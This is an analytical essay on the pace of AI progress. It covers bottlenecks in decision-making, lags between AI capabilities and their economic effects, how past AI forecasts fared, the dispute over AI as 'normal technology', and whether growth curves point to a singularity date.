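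In his 2018 paper *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg analyses the effects of time compression, his term for computers needing less and less time for a task. He starts from the premise that only relative speed matters. A "cybernetic gap" opens when a process runs too fast for the people or systems meant to control it. An "ethical gap" opens when computers pursue goals faster than people can reconsider them. Sandberg adds that a society may have a limited "change budget", which it exhausts if too much changes at once.

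Extra speed often matters little until it crosses a threshold set by something else. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds after impact to decide whether to fire the airbag. Electronics were fast enough for this by the early 1970s, and faster chips since then have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system is useful because it can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. A tenfold increase in speed can make something newly possible or make almost no difference. Competition can also push speed beyond what is useful to society. In some financial markets the fastest trader takes most of the gain, so every trader has a reason to speed up, even if doing so somewhat reduces safety.

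A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much a slow step limits the whole. If a fraction p of a job can run s times as fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

This has the same form as the formula for partly automated production. Suppose a law takes 36 months to pass, with 12 spent on research and drafting and 24 on consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI makes the research and drafting a hundred times as fast, the law still takes just over 24 months, so it passes about 1.5 times as fast. Passing it ten times as fast would require speeding up steps that take at least 90% of the original time.

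### Whether AI could speed up decisions

AI might speed up the slow domains too. Chan and colleagues note that it could accelerate safety research and help society adapt. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they could speed up together. In biology, defence is more likely to fall behind. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

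MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain bottlenecks. Some challenges may arrive before AI advice is good enough to trust, and others need action before then. For example, rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend building AI tools for collective decisions early, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use them.

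Advice from automated systems speeds up research and drafting, but people still have to read it, argue about it and vote. Delegating decisions to these systems could save much more time because it takes people out of the process. Airbags and train brakes show that delegation can work well when people have set a clear goal beforehand and can easily tell whether the system met it. But many political decisions involve a vote or a public hearing that gives people a chance to object, and a system that skipped this step would be making a different kind of decision. Some evidence, such as a drug's side effects after five years, also cannot be gathered faster. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be worse because they rest on little data.

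Delegation also creates new work, since someone has to check what the AI decides. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Having people check every decision uses up much of the time saved by delegating, but skipping the checks widens the cybernetic gap.

A more practical way to gain speed is to do the slow part early. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Italy's quick order against ChatGPT, for example, relied on existing powers. A legislature could debate at length what should happen if AI research passes a measured threshold, and let a regulator act within days when it does. But lawmakers would have to choose the right metric years before they needed it.

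## What unequal rates mean for forecasts

Most AI forecasts predict what models will be able to do, such as which tests they will pass by a given year. People who plan schools, taxes or labour laws need to know what will happen to jobs and output. That also depends on how long firms and institutions take to respond, which can be harder to predict than the technology.

### The chain from capability to effect

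In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides the path from a technology to its economic effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users adopt them, and finally people and organisations rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides match each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys of use, and economic statistics. A benchmark score is therefore direct evidence about the first stage only. The last stage can take decades. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years.

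Laws and institutions usually respond even later. Suppose an insurer expects AI to become able to settle claims on its own sometime between 2027 and 2031. The lags in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any lags.

| Step | Lag after the previous step | Earliest and latest dates | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | – | 2027–2031 | 2027–2031 |
| Companies sell a reliable product | 1–3 years | 2028–2034 | 2029–2033 |
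| Most insurers use it | 3–15 years | 2031–2049 | 2035–2045 |
| The gain shows up in output statistics | 2–10 years | 2033–2059 | 2040–2052 |
| New rules take effect | 1–7 years | 2034–2066 | 2044–2056 |

The 80% ranges assume that every value within a lag's limits is equally likely and that the lags are independent. A range w years wide then has a variance of w²/12, and the variances add up:

(4² + 2² + 12² + 8² + 6²) / 12 = 264 / 12 = 22

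The standard deviation of the final date is the square root of 22, or 4.7 years. A perfect forecast of when AI will be able to do the work would remove only about 6% of the variance and narrow the final range by about 3%, while knowing how long insurers will take to adopt the product would narrow it by a third.

Treating the steps as independent may understate the uncertainty, because a cautious industry could be slow at every step. If all the dates move together, the 80% range for the new rules widens to 2037–2063. The steps can also happen out of order. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT four months after its release, long before anyone could have found an effect on economic output.

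### A fixed lag and a growing quantity

The thing a rule regulates keeps changing while regulators write the rule. If they take two years and the regulated quantity grows 4.5-fold a year, it will be about 20 times larger (4.5²) by the time they finish. A quantity that grows by 2% a year would be only 4% larger, so the same procedure can be quick enough for one subject and far too slow for another.

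The lag also matters more when growth speeds up. If AI task lengths grow threefold a year, they are nine times as long after two years, but if they grow tenfold a year, they are a hundred times as long.

Suppose lawmakers want to cover only the most capable models, so they set a threshold just below the training compute of today's largest one. Two years later, the largest training run uses about 20 times the threshold, and many ordinary models may exceed it too, so it no longer singles out the leading models. If algorithmic efficiency also grows about 2.5-fold a year, developers can by then match the original model with roughly a sixth of its compute, and the threshold will miss some models as capable as the one that prompted the law.

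At this pace, the quantity doubles in about five and a half months. If the rule took longer than that to take effect, the quantity would have more than doubled by then. Few legislatures can act that quickly, but they can let a regulator update the threshold without a new law.

### Forecasting from past trends

For the first link in the chain, there is a well-tested way to forecast and to say how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In the simplest version, if y is the logarithm of cost, then

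y next year = y this year + μ + random shock

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it h years ahead.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks push the cost off its path, which adds K²h to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies any mistake by h. This adds K²h²/m, so

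expected squared error = K²(h + h²/m)

Most of the error in short forecasts comes from future shocks, but when h is larger than m, most of it comes from not knowing the trend. The next table shows the typical error for a technology whose yearly shocks are about 15% (K = 0.15). A factor of 2 means the true cost could easily be twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 10 past changes | Typical error with 40 past changes |
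|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.17 | factor of 1.16 |
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts using only the data available at some past date and comparing them with what happened next. Some technologies had much larger errors than others. But once they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for how far ahead the forecast was, the errors all followed roughly the same distribution. Their full model also allows for correlated shocks, because unusually fast progress in one year helps predict progress in the next.

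*Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites an earlier test in which Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts and a steady exponential trend did almost as well.

The method can also estimate the chance that one technology will overtake another. Suppose a new energy source costs twice as much as an old one. The log of the new source's cost falls by 0.10 a year with shocks of 0.15, while the log of the old source's cost has no trend and shocks of 0.05. Given 30 past yearly changes for each, the new source has about a 70% chance of being cheaper in ten years and a 92% chance in twenty. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts of this kind for solar panels.

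All this assumes that the drift stays the same. If it changes, the errors no longer cancel out, and the forecast falls further behind every year. If task lengths began to grow tenfold a year, a forecast that they would keep growing threefold would be too low by a factor of 11 after two years. Updating the trend helps only slowly. With a five-year average, one year at the new pace raises the estimated log growth rate from 1.1 to 1.34, when the true rate is 2.3. A shorter average adapts faster but makes it easier to mistake random shocks for changes in trend.

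*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) treats uneven progress as something to forecast. It tracks the top 1% of commercial products each year on measures such as the clock speed of computer memory, and records how long each run of advances and each gap between advances lasted. Its forecasts use this history and the range of products on sale, including how many are already close to the frontier.

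### How forecasts about AI have fared

AI forecasters faced a change of trend in 2024 and 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

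| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
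| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Forecasters misjudged some of these more than others. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% more than three years before then. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early, though Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The share of work tasks was about 1.4 times the forecast. The majority was right about GDP and jobs.

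The comparison makes the economic forecasts look better than they are, though. "No large effects" within 18 months is a safe prediction about an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3% a year. A forecaster who got annual growth wrong by a percentage point, a serious mistake in economics, would miss the level of GDP after 18 months by only about 1.5%. It would be fairer to divide each error by how much the measure normally varies, as Farmer and Lafond do. This would probably shrink the gap between capability and economic forecasts, but nobody has made that calculation for these predictions.

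Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

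A single technology forecast can also be more accurate in some parts than in others. According to a review quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, older forecasts by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson were close on company spending and on how much computing a dollar would buy, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65.

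Forecasts of social effects have sometimes been wrong about direction as well as speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the technology predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the world of 2026 "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, which Kokotajlo has conceded. They also note that many people expected AI to disrupt elections, which had not happened, while few foresaw how many users would turn to chatbots as companions. One essay is a small sample, but it suggests that adding a lag to a capability forecast may not be enough, because the forecaster also has to know which effect to expect.

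### The dispute over "normal technology"

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world soon. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among its best-known opponents. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. They argue that new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption each have their own speed limits.

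Their later guide adds that many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In medicine, for example, clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Narayanan makes a similar point about software. Before AI, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest included finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. Even instant coding would therefore make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

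*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as the "normal technology" essay, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

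Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, limited to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median date of February 2027.

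These methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Several rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report about their own work. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, much closer to what the older model predicted.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. This makes it easier to see where the two sides differ:

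| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon replace the best AI researchers? | Doubtful, because AI is weak at open-ended research | Likely in 2027 | Capability |
| Will AI then soon surpass experts at nearly everything? | No, because better AI research does not guarantee it | 35–65% before 2028 | Capability |
| How long will it take to transform society? | Decades | A decade or less | Lags |

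A person could accept the 2027 forecast and still expect long lags. A perfect drug designed by an AI in 2028 might not be approved until 2040. But the lags depend partly on capability. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. More reliable models would need less checking, so firms might adopt them faster.

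The evidence on AI's capability is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Narayanan also said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. But by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, apparently including a Millennium Prize problem. These problems were already well defined, so solving them does not settle whether AI can choose good research questions, though it does make it harder to argue that AI lacks creativity in general.

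The two sides have less new evidence about lags than about capabilities. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future rest more on beliefs about how technology changes history than on technical facts. That fits the dispute over lags, in which the "normal technology" side relies on comparisons with electricity and its opponents reply that electricity could not do research. It fits the dispute over capabilities less well, because a test of whether AI can do a particular piece of research can have a clear result within months.

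### What each side has revised

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought long delays were possible. *Introducing AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028 and describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

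In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

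By then the group's forecasts were already moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He moved it partly because the task lengths METR measures had grown faster. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. If task lengths double every four months, this cut alone makes the forecast about six months earlier, even with no new measurement of how fast AI is improving.

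In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They began to use company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alongside task length, but their dates barely changed that month. In November, METR's estimate led them to move their dates much earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought one was likely in 2027.

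Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view of capability more than their view of lags. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw little use in looking beyond the world they had described. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" a break occurs, such as AI improving itself. In November, Kapoor and colleagues said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do AI research.

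Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people and organisations to be the bottleneck, but some of their adoption figures look dated. Narayanan's slides give 0.5–3.5% as the share of American work hours that involve generative AI, while the survey by Bick and colleagues found nearly 6% in August 2025. Kapoor and colleagues now stress that societies can shorten some lags, for example by replacing parts of drug testing with computer simulations. If such reforms succeed, past technologies will be a poorer guide to how long AI takes to have its effects.

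Politics could also change when the capability arrives. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow frontier AI and governments to reach an international agreement. Their 2027 forecast assumes this does not happen, so a substantial slowdown would leave the forecast untested.

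## Whether growth curves point to one date

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois predicted in *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to past population, and the date was its pole, the point where the curve goes to infinity. Others have since fitted similar curves to economic output, share prices, lists of historical turning points and AI. If the curves for technology, the economy and society all had poles at about the same time, that would be good evidence for a single turning point.

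### Infinite population in November 2026

Von Foerster and two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can protect itself better against nature. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) explains the difference by comparing people with bacteria, which double at a steady pace in ideal conditions but cannot think.

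They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population, N:

growth rate = aN^(1/k)

This leads to

N = K / (T − t)^k

The best-fitting curve, with k = 0.99, was almost a plain hyperbola. Its pole, T, was at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, and the curve typically differed from the data by about 7%.

The exact day was partly a joke. To two decimal places, 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was the 13th. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points to the error of 5.5 years. That allows any date from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so an uneventful Friday in 2026 was never much of a test. The evidence against the curve is decades older:

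| Year | Actual population (billions) | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual growth per year since previous row | Growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 47 | 1.2% | 8.1% |

The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette, and then fell, while the curve had it rising. Population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s, so it stayed above the curve for about two more decades, and the departure was visible in the growth rate that much earlier than in the number of people. Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Shendruk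 (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also considers the formula right until the 1990s.

The formula gave a world population of more than a trillion for October 2026. The actual figure was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. He and his two colleagues wanted societies to limit families to a little over two children. Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) objected that a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, published in *Science* that year, had overlooked the humour. Rocha had discussed the equation with von Foerster, and describes its larger point as a warning that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. That reading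 fits the call for smaller families. But von Foerster and his colleagues also expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so they did not mean the whole argument as a joke.

### One date for people, output and share prices

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette made the broader claim that world population, world output and six share-price indexes were all heading for the same critical time, 2052 ± 10 years. They fitted the logarithms of the output and share-price series.

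They started with a simple curve:

x = A + B(T − t)^z

When z is negative, x goes to infinity at T. They then added waves that get shorter towards the pole by a constant ratio, as physicists have found in some materials before they break. The date of 2052 comes from the curves with waves:

| Series | Pole of the simple curve | Pole of the curve with waves |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 0–1998 | 2078 | 2056 (second-best fit: 2079) |
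| Dow Jones index, 1790–2000 | 2068 | 2053 |
| S&P index, 1871–2000 | 2067 | no date given |
| World output, 0–1998 | not fitted freely | not fitted freely |

Adding the waves cut the typical error for population to about a quarter, but it also added three adjustable numbers to a curve that had four, and the population series has few points. Johansen and Sornette estimated the ten-year margin by repeating the population fit on seven slightly different versions of the data. They left out the version that ended in 1970, which gave a clearly different result. For the Dow Jones, many curves fitted about equally well, so they kept the five whose parameters looked reasonable given earlier work on stock market crashes.

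World output adds very little support. Johansen and Sornette plotted its curve with poles in 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found the results satisfactory, which only means that the data do not rule out those dates. De Long had inferred the early output figures from population, so output and population agree partly because of how he made the estimates.

Their Dow Jones curve predicted an index between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From the start of 2000 to May 2024, it grew by an average of a little over 5% a year, which can be explained without a pole.

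Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They compared this to friction, which rounds off a sharp transition in a physical system, and noted that 80 years is only 4% of a 2,000-year record. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes their claim very hard to refute, because faster growth would count as an approach to the pole and slower growth as the rounding-off near it.

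### Why the dates are so loose

A larger exponent can offset a later pole. The table compares von Foerster's curve with one that has its pole in 2050 and an exponent of 1.09, chosen so that the two curves agree in 1000 and 1950.

| Year | Pole in 2026.87 (millions) | Pole in 2050 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 90 |
| 1000 | 187 | 187 |
| 1500 | 362 | 378 |
| 1800 | 833 | 894 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,561 |
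| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,432 |
| 2010 | 10,915 | 6,610 |

Up to 1950, the two curves never differ by much more than 7%, about the size of the typical error in the original fit. By 2010, one is 65% above the other. *End of the world in 2026?* gives a more extreme example, a curve with a pole around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17, which still matches the old data reasonably well.

The fitted curve depends only on the time left before its pole, the date at which it goes to infinity. Moving the pole from 2027 to 2050 changes that time by 2% for the year 1000 but by 30% for 1950. The estimated date therefore depends mainly on the last few data points, which are also the most affected if growth has begun to slow.

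Von Foerster's error of 5.5 years looks too small because it allows for scatter around the curve but assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the errors are independent. Johansen and Sornette point out that population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so neighbouring figures can easily share an error.

Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten. But the estimates did not keep converging. Data up to the 1950s gave a date of 2027. Johansen and Sornette's simple curve, with data up to 1998, gave 2078, which is 51 years later, although the data extended only about forty years further.

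### Lists of turning points

Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) applied the same kind of curve to the history of life and civilisation. Korotayev used two lists of major turning points. Kurzweil's list, from his book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with the origin of the galaxy, and the physicist Alexander Panov's starts with the origin of life. For each list, Korotayev calculated the rate of turning points as one divided by the time between neighbouring events. A hyperbola fitted each set of rates almost perfectly, reaching infinity in 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's.

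These dates are close to von Foerster's, but the way people compile such lists could produce them. Suppose a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago because recent history seems richer in important events. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be 9 years, 0.9 years and so on, adding up to 10 years. That puts the pole at the moment the historian writes the list, so a historian with the same habit in 1500 would have found a pole in 1500.

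Both of Korotayev's lists date from the early 2000s, and a difference of two or three decades is tiny in a record of billions of years. His results are therefore weak evidence of real acceleration towards the 2020s. Korotayev interpreted the pole as a turning point after which the pace of change would gradually slow, not as an explosion.

### When coupled quantities share a pole

Even if technology had a pole, the economy or society might not. Suppose technology, x, follows the simplest hyperbola:

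x = 1 / (T − t)

A second quantity, y, depends on x. Here y′ is the change in y per unit of time, and the pole is ten years away when y is 1. We can compare three forms of dependence:

| Years left | x | y if y′ = xy | y if y′ = √x | y if y′ = yx/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 7.3 | 11 |

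When y′ = xy, the growth rate of y is x, so y goes to infinity on the same date as x. When y′ = √x, y changes ever faster as that date approaches, but the total change stays finite because so little time is left. More generally, if y′ is a power of x, y goes to infinity on that date only if the exponent is at least 1.

In the last column, the growth rate of y is x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 1 however large x becomes. This could describe an economy in which better technology speeds growth until builders and customers cannot move any faster. At the pole, where x becomes infinite, y has reached only 11. If x stays unlimited afterwards, y grows only exponentially.

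*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar case for AI. A fixed share of AI labour goes into oversight (ways to monitor and control AI), and the rest improves AI capability, which has a pole. Oversight has the same pole only if its progress responds strongly enough to extra AI labour. With the paper's illustrative figures, the elasticity of that response must be at least 0.39.

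Oversight can fall behind capability even if both become infinite on the same date. This happens if that elasticity is 1 and each doubling of oversight halves the percentage rate of further progress. The ratio of oversight to capability then falls in proportion to the time left, so when a tenth of the time remains, the ratio is about a tenth of what it was.

So far x has affected y without any effect in return. If each drives the other, a shared pole is much more likely. Johansen and Sornette give equations for technology, A, and capital, K. With convenient exponents, they become

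A′ = A^0.5 × K

K′ = A^0.5 × K^0.5

If either quantity stays constant, the other grows only as the square of time. If both grow, they reach infinity on the same date, T, with A growing as 1/(T − t)^6 and K as 1/(T − t)^4. Johansen and Sornette use this kind of coupling to explain why population and the economy should have the same critical time. Coupling could have this effect, but whether it does depends on the strength of the links, and the fitted dates are too imprecise to tell.

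### Why a pole needs ever shorter cycles

These equations assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but real feedback takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore models AI self-improvement as a series of cycles in which each AI system helps to build a better one. The length of a cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, determines whether there can be a pole.

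If every cycle takes three months, only forty fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total after ten years is still finite, however much each cycle adds. Even if capability squares in every cycle, it grows very quickly but does not become infinite at any finite date.

A pole requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so their durations must add up to a finite total. Durations of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink to zero, but too slowly, so their total is infinite. The gains from the cycles must add up to infinity, but they need not get larger, because adding the same amount in every cycle is enough.

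Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and capability doubles with each cycle. All the cycles together take 24 months, so capability becomes infinite at that point. Now suppose no cycle can take less than one month. The first four still take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but the rest take a month each. After 24 months, capability is 32 times its starting level, and it keeps doubling every month.

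Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Designing new chip-making machines can take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but improving only that part soon stops helping. Ord thinks growth will probably start out exponential at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens the cycles, become exponential again at a much faster pace, and finally level off.

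This makes it harder to tell from data whether growth has a pole. A growth rate can rise forever without one, as it does in Kurzweil's model of growth. The existence of a pole depends on all future cycles, so no finite record can prove it or rule it out. Ord suggests that developers report how long their cycles take, because shortening cycles would be more informative than rapid growth alone.

The mathematics does not determine how low the minimum is. If AI systems could make large improvements to themselves within hours, a hyperbola might describe their progress well over a very wide range before the minimum mattered. Ord accepts this and adds that growth without a pole can still be dangerous. If AI made research only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

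### How uncertain the date would be

Li and colleagues show that even if AI research had a pole and we knew the equation, the date could still be very uncertain, because the timing of discoveries is unpredictable. In their model, improvements come at random times, each multiplies capability by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as capability rises.

They borrow their main figures from Chan and colleagues. Progress starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, and each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If every improvement is a doubling, the average waits add up to

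4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months

The waits shrink fast enough to meet Ord's condition, but only because the model assumes that they can shrink without limit.

The result depends heavily on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. The table also gives the earliest time an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. All times are in months.

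| Size of each improvement | Average time to the pole | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When each improvement is small, short and long waits between improvements mostly cancel out, so the date at which the curve goes to infinity can be predicted early. But when each improvement is large, most of the time before that date can pass during the first few waits, and an observer has little evidence of when it will come until it is close.

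Acceleration quickly becomes easier to detect as improvements accumulate. By the twentieth improvement, the logarithm of the arrival rate has moved about twice as far from its starting value as it had by the tenth, and every earlier wait adds evidence too. The total evidence therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement speeds up the next by an eighth as much, an observer needs only about four times as many improvements to detect the acceleration.

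The test also assumes that the observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and the size of any acceleration, and knows that any acceleration would have begun with the first improvement. Real observers see only model releases and benchmark scores, and have to estimate the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that not knowing the starting rate would by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they have not proved this.

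Uncertainty about the pole's date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average. For an observer who expects the pole in two years, that is a standard deviation of about nine months, and for an observer who expects it in two months, one of about three weeks.

Uncertainty about the return to research matters even more. A pole exists in this model only if the return is above 1. Li and colleagues use an estimate with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, which puts the chance of a pole at 74%. If there is one, the median time to it is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it is more than five years away and a 7% chance that it is more than ten. The average time is infinite, because the pole can be almost any distance away when the return is barely above 1.

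If improvements take a fixed time to put into use, the pole disappears and capability stays finite on every date. Suppose new ideas help AI research only after three months of training and deployment. In the version of the model without randomness, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, capability would rise from 100 times today's level to 10,000 times in 6.4 months and 100 million times in 12.7, which is still explosive by ordinary standards. The proof assumes that all feedback from better AI is delayed, so some immediate feedback could bring the pole back.

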